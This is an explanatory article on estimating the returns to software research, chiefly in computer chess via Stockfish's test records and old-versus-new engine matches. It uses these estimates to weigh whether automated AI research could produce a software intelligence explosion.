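# Returns to software research in chess, Go, computer vision, SAT solving and linear programming

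## What returns to research effort are and how they are estimated

The returns to research effort, written r, relate progress in a field to the work behind it. In software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If doubling research input makes programs twice as efficient, r is one. If it makes them four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice and r is two. Economists have estimated the same quantity for computer hardware, crop yields and medicine. More recently, AI researchers have estimated it for chess engines, image recognition and programs that solve logic and optimisation problems. They want to know whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems took over the research that improves AI systems.

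The idea that AI progress might speed up goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies this idea to software. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, calls such accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion. But each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows progress. Whether r is above or below one depends on whether this growing difficulty or the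 feedback loop is stronger.

### Software efficiency

Software efficiency is the factor by which better software cuts the computation needed for the same result. If a 2015 chess program needs 40 seconds a move to play at a certain strength, and the 2020 version needs only 10 seconds on the same laptop to play as well, efficiency has risen fourfold, or by two doublings. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), the main methodological work on the subject, measures the progress of the open-source chess engine Stockfish in this way.

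A single efficiency figure is always an average of some kind. A new method may save little on small problems and a great deal on large ones, and the computation needed for one benchmark may fall quickly while that for a broader one hardly changes. AI research also distinguishes training efficiency (less computation to train a model to a given level) from running efficiency (less computation to use it afterwards). The argument about AI doing its own research depends on running efficiency, but much of the available data is about training efficiency.

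### The Jones law of motion

The usual equation linking efficiency to research comes from growth economics. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise an economy's productivity, and Erdil and colleagues carry it over to software:

(1/A) dA/dt = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

Here A is software efficiency and dA/dt is its rate of increase, so the left side is a proportional growth rate. A value of 0.5 means growth of 50% a year. I is research input, which is measured differently across estimates, such as by the number of authors, papers or tests run, or by money spent. The constant theta scales the growth rate and does not affect r.

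The exponent lambda measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research input at a given moment. If lambda is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If lambda is 0.5, the pace rises only 1.4 times, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's results and spend effort on coordination. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent beta measures how quickly further progress gets harder as efficiency rises. If beta is one, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace of progress for the same number of researchers. This is called "fishing out" because the easiest improvements are found first.

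Take lambda as 0.6 and beta as 0.4. Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, about 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then divides it by 2^0.4, about 1.3. It takes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 doublings of efficiency to use up the boost from one doubling of researchers, and that number is the returns to research effort:

r = lambda / beta

There is a quick way to estimate r without knowing lambda or beta. Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, gA and gI. This is steady growth. The left side of the Jones law is then the constant gA, so the right side has to stay constant as well, and the rise in I^lambda must exactly offset the fall in A^(−beta). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

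lambda × gI = beta × gA, and so r = lambda / beta = gA / gI

The last expression is the naive ratio. If efficiency grows by 30% a year while the number of researchers grows by 20%, the naive ratio is 1.5.

Outside steady growth, the naive ratio gA/gI can be badly wrong. If the number of researchers in a field never changes, they still make progress, so gA is positive while gI is zero, and the ratio is infinite whatever the true value of r. In computer chess, the naive ratio was nearly three times as high as the value Erdil and colleagues got from a full fit. They show that when research input is rising, the ratio becomes accurate as lambda gets large, so it is least reliable in fields where extra researchers add little to the pace of progress.

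Some researchers, including Forethought, define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Outside steady growth, this generally matches lambda/beta only when lambda is one. In the solved equation, A^beta rises in proportion to the sum of I^lambda over time, which equals cumulative research only if lambda is one.

### Why the threshold lies at one

Forethought's report illustrates the mechanism with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time, because the number of papers required triples.

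If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before (two, then three, then four and a half), the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. The boundary between the two cases is the point where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles too and every doubling takes the same time.

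The same dividing line follows from the Jones law. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain account of the 2024 work from the research institute where its authors worked, assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. If A is running efficiency, the research input is I = c × A: when efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the law gives

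(1/A) dA/dt = theta × c^lambda × A^(lambda − beta)

Since theta and c are fixed, the growth rate now depends only on A. If lambda exceeds beta, or equivalently if r exceeds one, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises with efficiency, so progress accelerates. If lambda equals beta, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. If lambda is less than beta, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, so progress slows.

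Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same substitution but uses r for the exponent 1 + lambda − beta rather than for lambda/beta. Both quantities pass one when lambda passes beta, but otherwise they differ. In the example above, Ord's r is 1.2 and lambda/beta is 1.5.

If I = c × A, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before. Forethought works through a case where the first doubling takes one month and lambda is 1, which makes the factor 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At r = 3 it is 0.63, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the last.

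| Length of doubling (days) | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| All five together | 300 | 150 | about 73 |

Even at r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, there are five doublings within a year, a 32-fold gain. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of frontier AI progress in 2025, including better hardware and larger budgets. At r = 3, the equation reaches infinity in just under three months.

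These figures depend on lambda as well as r. If lambda is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling at r = 3 takes 79% as long as the previous one, rather than 63%. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 16% longer than the previous one, rather than 35%. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the gap between lambda and beta determines by how much.

There must be some limit to what a given stock of chips can do, so software efficiency cannot become infinite, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Ord adds that improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time because a new system has to be designed, trained and put to work. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. An r above one is therefore better read as a forecast that growth will accelerate for as long as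 the equation holds than as a forecast of the date when efficiency becomes infinite.

The more serious doubt is about the step I = c × A, which treats research as pure thinking. Epoch AI points out that software research also needs experiments, which use chips, and that better software may not greatly reduce the computing power they need. If so, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. The historical records have the same problem, since researchers made their past gains while computing power was growing quickly, and nobody has watched a field advance for long on fixed hardware. But the assumption of fixed chips understates the case, because in practice companies would keep buying chips.

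### Four ways to estimate r

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods, which differ mainly in how much data they need.

The naive ratio needs only the average growth rates of efficiency and research input over the same period, so it suits rough calculations. It assumes steady growth, but the two averages cannot show whether growth was steady.

Linear regression estimates lambda and beta separately. In logarithms, the Jones law is approximately linear, with the log of the growth rate equal to a constant, minus beta times log A, plus lambda times log I. The regression requires frequent measurements. Efficiency must also rise at every step, because a period without progress has zero growth and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

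If efficiency and input have both grown exponentially at steady rates, log A and log I rise together, and no statistical technique, however elaborate, can separate their effects. Steady growth makes the naive ratio correct, but it also means the data determine only lambda/beta, not the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with the productivity of the US economy, where the correlation between the two series is 0.974. For telling lambda from beta, this makes 67 yearly observations equivalent to about three.

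Maximum likelihood estimation adds random noise to the Jones law and searches for the values of lambda, beta and the other parameters that make the observed history most probable. It can handle years of decline and, with a suitable choice of noise, sudden jumps. It needs a long, detailed record, and a poor choice of noise can distort the estimates.

Maximum likelihood also lets one test whether research input has any detectable effect, which the simpler methods tend to skip. One fits the model twice, once with lambda free and once with lambda fixed at zero, and compares the fits. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, the naive estimate of r is 0.27 and the maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.25, but Erdil and colleagues could not reject a lambda of zero (p = 0.13). The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for the value of r if the measured number of researchers has no demonstrable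 effect on productivity, and support for such an effect has to come from other evidence.

Analysts can use Bayesian updating when data are scarce, even if the only evidence on output is one average speed-up over a decade or two. The analyst begins with a prior, a spread of plausible values for each unknown, and reweights it according to how well each combination of values explains the observations. The result is a credible interval, the range that holds a stated share of the probability. Erdil and colleagues started with a prior that put r between about 0.03 and 37 with 90% probability. In four software fields, a single observation narrowed that range so that its upper end was between 3 and 13 times its lower end. However, the analyst cannot tell from one observation whether the model is wrong, and the estimate remains sensitive to the prior.

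Data-rich methods need at least four data points, where a data point is a period over which both efficiency growth and research input are known. The Jones law has three unknowns (theta, lambda and beta), so estimating them takes at least three data points. Real records are noisy, and even the simplest noise term adds a fourth unknown, its size, which requires a fourth data point. Four data points are therefore the minimum for the noisy model to have a determinate answer, and a trustworthy fit takes many more. If the four periods are consecutive, they require five dated measurements of efficiency. With fewer than four data points, the data-poor methods apply, and they need a prior to make up for the missing data.

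### Why the estimates come from narrow fields

Each of these methods requires records of efficiency and research input over the same years. Frontier AI companies publish too little of either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* urges policymakers to find out how far these companies have automated their research, and Forethought wants the companies to measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. Meanwhile, researchers have studied fields where these records are public.

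Researchers consulted such records before they estimated r. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns a mind would get from using its abilities to improve itself. He proposed that people on every side of the debate turn their views into explicit growth curves and test them against history, including the history of chess, Moore's law and human evolution. The chess computer Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 on an ordinary processor running 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Yudkowsky suggested modelling the progress of chess programs as a function of computing resources and the cumulative time engineers spend on the algorithms, rather than only as a trend over the years. This resembles the Jones law, although Yudkowsky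 did not fit an equation of that kind. In the same year, Katja Grace surveyed algorithmic progress in six domains for the same institute.

A record of efficiency is often easier to find than a record of the research behind it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) popularised r as a measure, chose their cases largely by whether they could match an output with the research that produced it. They had a good series for the falling price of light but left it out because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they did not know how to add up the research behind all of them. This problem is smaller in a narrow field, which draws on fewer separate lines of research.

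Computer chess comes closest to having full records of both research input and output. For output, Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves playing strength, which researchers can convert into an equivalent saving in computation. For input, a public server logs the tests they run on proposed changes. In most other software fields, researchers measure output as an average speed-up between two dates and approximate input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

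Even in chess, it is debatable whether the input should include only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group starts small and can grow much faster than the broad one, and for the same gain in efficiency, a faster-growing input gives a lower estimate of r.

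## Computer chess: estimates from Stockfish's test records

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the test records of the chess engine Stockfish and estimated the returns to research effort at 0.825 (standard error 0.15), a little below the threshold of one. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for four other software fields because the chess data are better. It treats the result as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, if AI research resembles chess engine research.

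### Stockfish, Fishtest and Elo

A chess engine chooses a move by trying out sequences of moves, scoring the positions they lead to, and picking the move with the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. The number of possible sequences grows too fast to check them all, so the engine drops most of them early. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per position at a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually available. Developers can strengthen an engine by improving this search, improving how it scores positions, or making the same code run faster.

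Marco Costalba started Stockfish in 2008 from an older engine by Tord Romstad, and a community of volunteers now maintains it. In May 2013 Costalba announced a public testing server in a forum post, *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*. When a developer submits a patch, a small change to the code, volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one in the background. The server collects the results and stops the test once they are statistically significant. A typical patch must first pass in short games, with ten seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then in long games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Most patches fail. For version 15, released in April 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before that release.

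The developers measure playing strength in Elo points, the rating system that human players use. The system turns the gap between two ratings into an expected result. In Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a statistics magazine, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a draw counts as half a win, a lead of D points gives an expected score of

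1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point Elo lead therefore means scoring about 64%. Single patches gain far less. One patch from April 2025, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025), won 102,068 long games, lost 101,012 and drew 197,390. That is a gain of about 0.9 points, and it took all 400,470 games to distinguish it from chance.

### Measuring efficiency and research input

The Jones law needs software efficiency, and Elo measures strength. The two are connected because a faster program looks further ahead in the same time and so plays better. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements that the developers publish, each 1% of extra speed adds 1.43 Elo points in long games. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship in its exponential form:

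efficiency gain = exp(Elo gap / 142.987)

A 99-point gap counts as one doubling of efficiency, and a 198-point gap as two. If this year's version is 99 points stronger than last year's when both have equal time, then under the formula, it is equal to last year's version on a machine twice as fast.

Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 measurements of efficiency from the Stockfish developers' published ratings, which begin in 2013. They used the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day as their measure of research input.

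### The jump of 2020

For most of its history, Stockfish scored positions with rules that programmers wrote by hand. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to score positions instead, called NNUE (short for "efficiently updatable neural network"). Yu Nasu had designed it two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Only one or two pieces change with each move, so the program updates just the part of the network's first layer that depends on those pieces. This makes the network fast enough to score a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. When the Stockfish developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 test, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

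On Computer Chess Index (2026), a site that rates engines on one type of processor, Stockfish gained 105 points in long games between version 11 in January 2020 and version 12 that September. It had gained 104 points in the previous three years. By the conversion formula, 105 points is slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers' own regression tests, matches of 40,000 games each, show the same sharp rise directly after the NNUE merge.

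A jump like this is hard to reconcile with the usual model of noise, which assumes that random shocks follow a normal distribution, so that changes many times larger than the typical one practically never happen. Under that model, the 2020 jump has to be explained either by the research input of that period or by large shocks throughout the record. Erdil and colleagues note that this can bias the estimates of lambda and beta.

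They therefore drew the shocks from a wider family, the stable distributions. One parameter of this family sets how often extreme values occur. At 2 the distribution is normal, and lower values make extremes more common. They also set the skew to its maximum, so that sudden jumps could only go upward. Running more tests speeds up the model's clock, so both gradual progress and lucky jumps arrive sooner. Given the efficiency at one reading and the number of tests run before the next, the model assigns a probability to every efficiency that could have followed. Erdil and colleagues estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. Even with this wider family, a jump as large as the one in 2020 was rare when they simulated histories from the fitted model.

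### The fitted values

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| beta | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r = lambda/beta | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. With a lambda of 0.392, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. With a beta of 0.476, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 28% for the same number of tests.

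If AI systems with these returns did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(0.476 − 0.392), or about 1.06, times as long as the one before. The tenth doubling would take about 1.7 times as long as the first, so progress would be much closer to steady exponential growth than to growth that quickly dies out.

Erdil and colleagues could reject a lambda of zero for chess, but not for the US economy. If the number of tests had no effect on progress, letting lambda vary would improve the fit by at least as much as they found about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). The number of tests was also less closely correlated with efficiency than the number of researchers was in the economic data, so they could estimate lambda and beta separately with fairly small errors.

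Erdil and colleagues then fitted the model to the first 80% of the readings, once with lambda free and once with lambda at zero, and checked how well each version predicted the rest. The version with lambda free gave the unseen readings a probability about 16 times as high (a difference of 2.79 nats). They chose the 80% cut so that the NNUE jump fell in the data used for fitting. With an earlier cut, both versions would have been fitted with almost normal noise, and the comparison would have depended on which one happened to handle a single jump better. They describe the evidence that tests matter as significant but weaker than they would like.

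### Why the naive ratio fails in chess

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year on average, and the number of tests grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive estimate of the returns to research of about 2.4, compared with the fitted estimate of 0.825.

Stockfish was nowhere near the steady growth that the naive ratio assumes. With r at 0.825, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of 0.825 × 23%, or about 19% a year. The actual rate was almost three times as high. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating shows what should happen next:

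growth rate of gA = lambda × gI − beta × gA

The right side is zero in steady growth. With the chess values, it is 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 ≈ −0.17, so the pace of progress should have been falling by about 17% a year.

A young project improves quickly at first because it has easy improvements left to find. In Fishtest's first twelve months Stockfish gained 120 Elo points, which the formula converts into a 2.3-fold rise in efficiency. Growth also returns slowly to its steady rate. In a ten-year run of the fitted equation without noise, starting at the pace that gives average growth of 55% a year, efficiency is still growing by about 30% a year at the end.

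Most of the progress came from testing at all, and much less came from the rise in the number of tests. In the same noiseless calculation, Fishtest would still have produced about four-fifths of the doublings if its test volume had never grown. The naive ratio is calculated as if the growth in testing produced all of them.

### Doubts about the input

The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below one. If the model is right and the errors are roughly normal, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value exceeds one. The standard error reflects only the scatter of the data under this model, not the possibility that the number of tests is the wrong measure of research input or that Elo is a poor guide to efficiency.

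The number of tests depends on both developers' ideas and donated computing power. When volunteers lend more processors, Fishtest can finish more tests per day, even if developers have no more ideas. By the release of version 16 in 2023, the Stockfish team could spread its tests over tens of thousands of processor cores. The estimate of r therefore measures the return to developers and computing power growing together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of developers could grow freely, but the stock of chips would stay fixed.

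Tests also vary in size. The April 2025 patch passed a short-game test of 62,496 games and a long-game test of 400,470 games, with each long game lasting about six times as long as a short one. Both tests count equally, though the long-game test used nearly 40 times as much processor time. Smaller improvements take more games to detect, and a gain half as large takes about four times as many. If average test size has risen for this reason, the number of tests understates how fast the computing used to develop Stockfish has grown, and faster growth in that input would mean a lower r.

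Some of the research behind Stockfish never went through Fishtest. NNUE came from shogi programmers. The developers also train Stockfish's networks on evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine that runs on graphics chips. For version 18, they used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The test count leaves out the work and computing that went into Leela.

The amount of testing may also depend on how well the research is going, a problem economists call endogeneity. After NNUE arrived, developers had a new part of the program to tune. If they ran more tests because prospects had improved, the tests caused only part of the progress that accompanied them, and the fit overstates lambda. If they run more tests when improvements become scarce, the fit understates it.

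The standard remedy for endogeneity is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing the number of tests. A month-long loan of thousands of processors to Fishtest, made for reasons unrelated to chess, would come close. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument that was both believable and well enough documented, and they warn that endogeneity could overturn their finding that tests matter. Instruments usually make estimates noisier, so even a good one might not settle the question.

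### The exchange rate between Elo and efficiency

The conversion from Elo to efficiency may matter more than any of the doubts about the input, because r is proportional to the number of doublings each Elo point is worth. If each point is worth k times as many doublings as the formula assumes, measured efficiency A becomes A^k. The Jones law fits A^k exactly as well as it fits A, with the same lambda and with beta divided by k, so r becomes k times as large.

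The exchange rate between speed and Elo is higher in short games than in long ones. The Stockfish developers measured 2.10 Elo points for each 1% of extra speed in short games, or about 146 points per doubling, compared with 99 per doubling in long games. The two rates give similar estimates when each is applied to ratings from the same kind of game. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 521 points in short games between versions 8 and 18, which converts to a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and 348 points in long games, which converts to an 11-fold gain.

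A more serious problem is that the developers recommend these rates only for speed-ups below about 5%, while the record spans gaps of several hundred points. Extra time also adds fewer points as engines get stronger. In one tournament between releases, 20% more thinking time added 38 points for Stockfish 7 and about 25 for Stockfish 15. This is partly because top engines draw almost every game from a balanced opening, so added strength rarely turns into wins. A match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, but it corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points.

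The developers also compared versions directly by giving an old one more time until it drew level with a new one. In long games on equal time, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points, which the formula converts into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. But Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind with eight times as much time, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much to draw level. In short games it needed about six times as much, whereas the short-game rate would give 2.2 times.

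The result of such a match also depends on the opening positions. The 164-point lead came from positions that favour one side, which produce fewer draws. With a different set of openings, the same two versions at the same speed were only 72 points apart, which the formula would convert to a 1.65-fold gain.

If 16 times the thinking time makes up for 164 points, a doubling is worth about 41 points rather than 99. Applying that rate to the whole record would raise r from 0.83 to about 2.0. That is surely too high, because extra time was worth more to the older versions, which make up most of the record. In the 2023 test without NNUE's fast updates, the engine ran at 54% of its normal speed and lost 68 points, which implies 76 points per doubling and an r of about 1.07.

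All of these figures for recent versions indicate that a fixed rate of 99 points per doubling understates recent gains, which makes progress seem to slow down more than it did. The fit then puts beta too high and r too low. This error alone could easily mean that the chess value of r is above one, and the standard error of 0.15 does not reflect it. Rerunning old and new programs on the same machine avoids converting points to doublings, because it directly measures how much computation each program needs to reach a given strength.

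### Stockfish's progress since the estimate

Stockfish has had four major releases since version 15. The developers test each release against the previous one and report the largest gain they found, so their figures are closer to upper bounds than to averages.

| Version | Release | Gain over the previous major version (developers) | Rating in long games (Computer Chess Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
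| 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 3605 |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | 3607 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | 3617 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 3627 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | not yet rated in March 2026 |

Versions 16 and 17 together gained up to 96 points over about two years and five months. By the formula of Erdil and colleagues, that is efficiency growth of about 32% a year. Version 18 and version 19 (released on 5 September 2026) together gained up to 90 points in two years, or about 37% a year. Both rates are well below the earlier average of 55%, as the fitted equation predicts for a project past its early period of rapid gains.

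The same equation also predicts that the pace kept falling between the two periods, by about 7% a year, but the release figures show no fall. This is only mild evidence that returns are somewhat better than the fit implies, because the reported gains are maxima and come from a handful of matches.

Progress looks much slower in the Computer Chess Index, where Stockfish gained only 22 points in long games and 92 points in short ones from version 15 to version 18. The index's games start from one standard set of openings, so draws probably hide part of the improvement.

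Progress has instead sped up when measured by the computing that a newer version saves. When the Stockfish team released version 17, it told users of version 14 that the new version could analyse their games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. In long games, the gain over the 38 months between those two versions was 16-fold, so efficiency more than doubled every year, faster than the 55% average of the earlier record.

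There is less evidence on research input. By November 2026 volunteers' computers had played more than 10.3 billion games on Fishtest, using over 20,900 years of processor time. If the number of games had grown by 23% a year throughout, with a billion in the year to April 2022, the total would be about 13 billion. Testing has therefore probably grown more slowly in recent years than in the record behind the estimate, although games and tests are different units. If so, Stockfish has kept up its Elo gains over the last four years while research input grew more slowly than before.

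## Computer chess: old and new programs on the same hardware

In a rerun experiment, a researcher adjusts the thinking time of an old chess engine and a new one until they play equally well, as the Stockfish developers did with versions 14 and 17. The ratio of the old engine's thinking time to the new one's is the gain in software efficiency.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a careful version of this experiment, to separate better software from software that is merely better suited to bigger computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, explain the difference with two algorithms for the same problem, one whose steps grow with the square of the problem size N and one whose steps grow in proportion to N but start from a high base. Suppose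 they need N² and 100 × N steps. At N = 10, the second algorithm is ten times slower, so someone with a slow machine and small problems would be right to ignore it. At N = 10,000, it is a hundred times faster.

Christiano therefore proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's computing until the new engine barely wins. This measures how much software has improved at the old programmers' task, though it understates the gain if nobody tunes engines for slow machines any more. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter raises the old engine's computing until it catches up. That result also includes gains from adapting to bigger computers.

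Christiano also wanted to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books and endgame tables (stored solutions for positions with few pieces). Programmers built some of these with large computers, so counting them would overstate what human research achieved. These adjustments seem to matter little. The largest endgame tables, which fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo points, and memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

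### A modern engine on an old machine

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run half of this experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Hippke played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and a series of older engines. Stockfish 8 was released in 2016, before Stockfish had a neural network. To simulate older computers, Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could search and used old benchmarks to match each limit to a year's hardware.

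Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2,850 points, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, when the program was limited to 68 million instructions a second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 runs about 70 million, so Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer three years before he lost to Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, in 1997.

Hippke put the largest gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the past at 100-fold to 1,000-fold in computing. On the slower machines of the 386 era, around 1989, the gap was smaller. A very slow machine can do little with any algorithm, and extra computing is worth far more Elo there, so the old engine needs less of it to make up a given deficit. Hippke also collected results for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, that show how quickly the value of a doubling falls:

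| Positions searched per move | Elo gained by the doubling | Extra computing that makes up 100 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 1.3-fold |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 1.4-fold |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 2.4-fold |

For Stockfish 8, the value of a doubling fell further. Halving its time from 90 seconds to 45 lowered its rating by only 14 points, although Hippke played just 100 games at that setting, too few to measure such a small difference well.

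All these tests probably overstate the strength of modern engines on old hardware a little, because Hippke's 2020 matches did not reduce memory to historical levels. This matters more for engines with neural networks. A forum poster in *The future of computer chess* estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would search about 350 positions a second on a 386 and still play above 3,000, but its network would not fit in that machine's memory.

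### An old engine on a modern machine

The other half of the experiment is harder, because a modern engine may never lose. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested Rebel 6, from a line of engines that had won the world computer championship in 1992, against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that the gap is large but not how large. Based on Rebel's rating on a 1990s processor, Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games, so collecting ten draws would have taken 15 days on one processor core.

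Hippke then compared two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. In games of 30 seconds or less, the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. That means efficiency grew by about 54% a year over the eight years.

This match checks the fixed exchange rate behind the Stockfish estimate of r. The developers' own tests put the two versions 631 points apart. Erdil and colleagues' formula converts that into an 83-fold gain, well above the 32-fold gain in the match. If the formula overstated gains in the same proportion throughout the record, r would be about 0.65 instead of 0.825. However, the more recent matches between versions 14 and 17 suggested that the formula understates gains, especially in long games. Hippke tested only very fast games, in which an old engine probably needs less extra computation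 to catch up, so the figure for long games is likely to be above 32-fold.

### Christiano's comparison

Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He avoided later versions of Stockfish because they contain a neural network, and he wanted to count only the computing an engine uses during a game, not the computing used to develop it.

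With Stockfish 8, a team could have won the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000-fold. Hippke's benchmarks suggest a similar gain from hardware. Stockfish examines about 6,200 positions a second on a 1995 Pentium and 71 million on a 2021 desktop processor, more than 11,000 times as many. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software.

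Comparing the same engines over the same years at the playing strength of 2015 gives the opposite result, and software looks far more important than hardware. The programs of 1995 gain so little from extra computing at that strength that no practical amount would let them reach it.

Write C_old(S) for the computing the old engine needs to reach strength S, and C_new(S) for what the new one needs. The measured gain in software efficiency is

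G(S) = C_old(S) / C_new(S)

G has a single value only if the new engine saves the same proportion of computing at every strength. In chess it saves a larger proportion at higher strengths. Reruns therefore give very different rates of progress depending on where the experimenter matches the engines:

| Engines | Strength at which they are matched | Software gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
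| Fritz (1995) and Stockfish 8 (2016) | Fritz, 1995 | about 50-fold | about 20% |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) and 13 (2021) | Stockfish 13, fast games | 32-fold | about 54% |
| Stockfish 2 (about 2010) and 14.1 or later (2022) | Stockfish in 2022 | about 400-fold | about 70% |

The last row is an estimate by the Stockfish developer Vondele, relayed by a poster in the forum thread *Software vs hardware* (2022). The strength at which the engines are matched explains only part of the spread, because the rows cover different years and Stockfish may have improved faster than earlier engines. In *The future of computer chess*, a poster reports an even more extreme result, with Stockfish decisively beating Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, without its neural network and with a thousandth of Fruit's time. The poster gives no details of the games, so this is weaker evidence than Hippke's matches.

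The estimate of r can fall below or above one depending on the playing strength at which the programs are compared. Suppose research input doubled seven times between 1995 and 2016. A 50-fold efficiency gain is 5.6 doublings, which gives a naive ratio of 0.8. If the gain at a higher strength were 1,000-fold, it would be ten doublings and the ratio would be 1.4.

For a software intelligence explosion, the lower figure seems the better guide. With a fixed stock of chips, software would not gain from adapting to bigger computers, so the relevant measure is how much less computing new software needs to match the old. Christiano similarly argues that a team that brought 20 years of chess progress back to 1995 could have spent 50 times less on computing than the leader. But 50-fold is probably too low even for this purpose, since modern developers do not write engines for 1995 machines and could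 presumably do better if they tried. Some gains in language models also depend on scale, so the same choice between figures arises there.

### How much of the progress came from hardware

Several researchers have estimated how much of the progress in computer chess came from hardware and how much from software. Adamczewski (2022) studied how engines improved at a fixed clock speed and, as Erdil and Besiroglu report, found hardware roughly twice as important as software. Katja Grace's earlier survey, which AI Impacts summarises in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, is consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress, although the estimates are very noisy.

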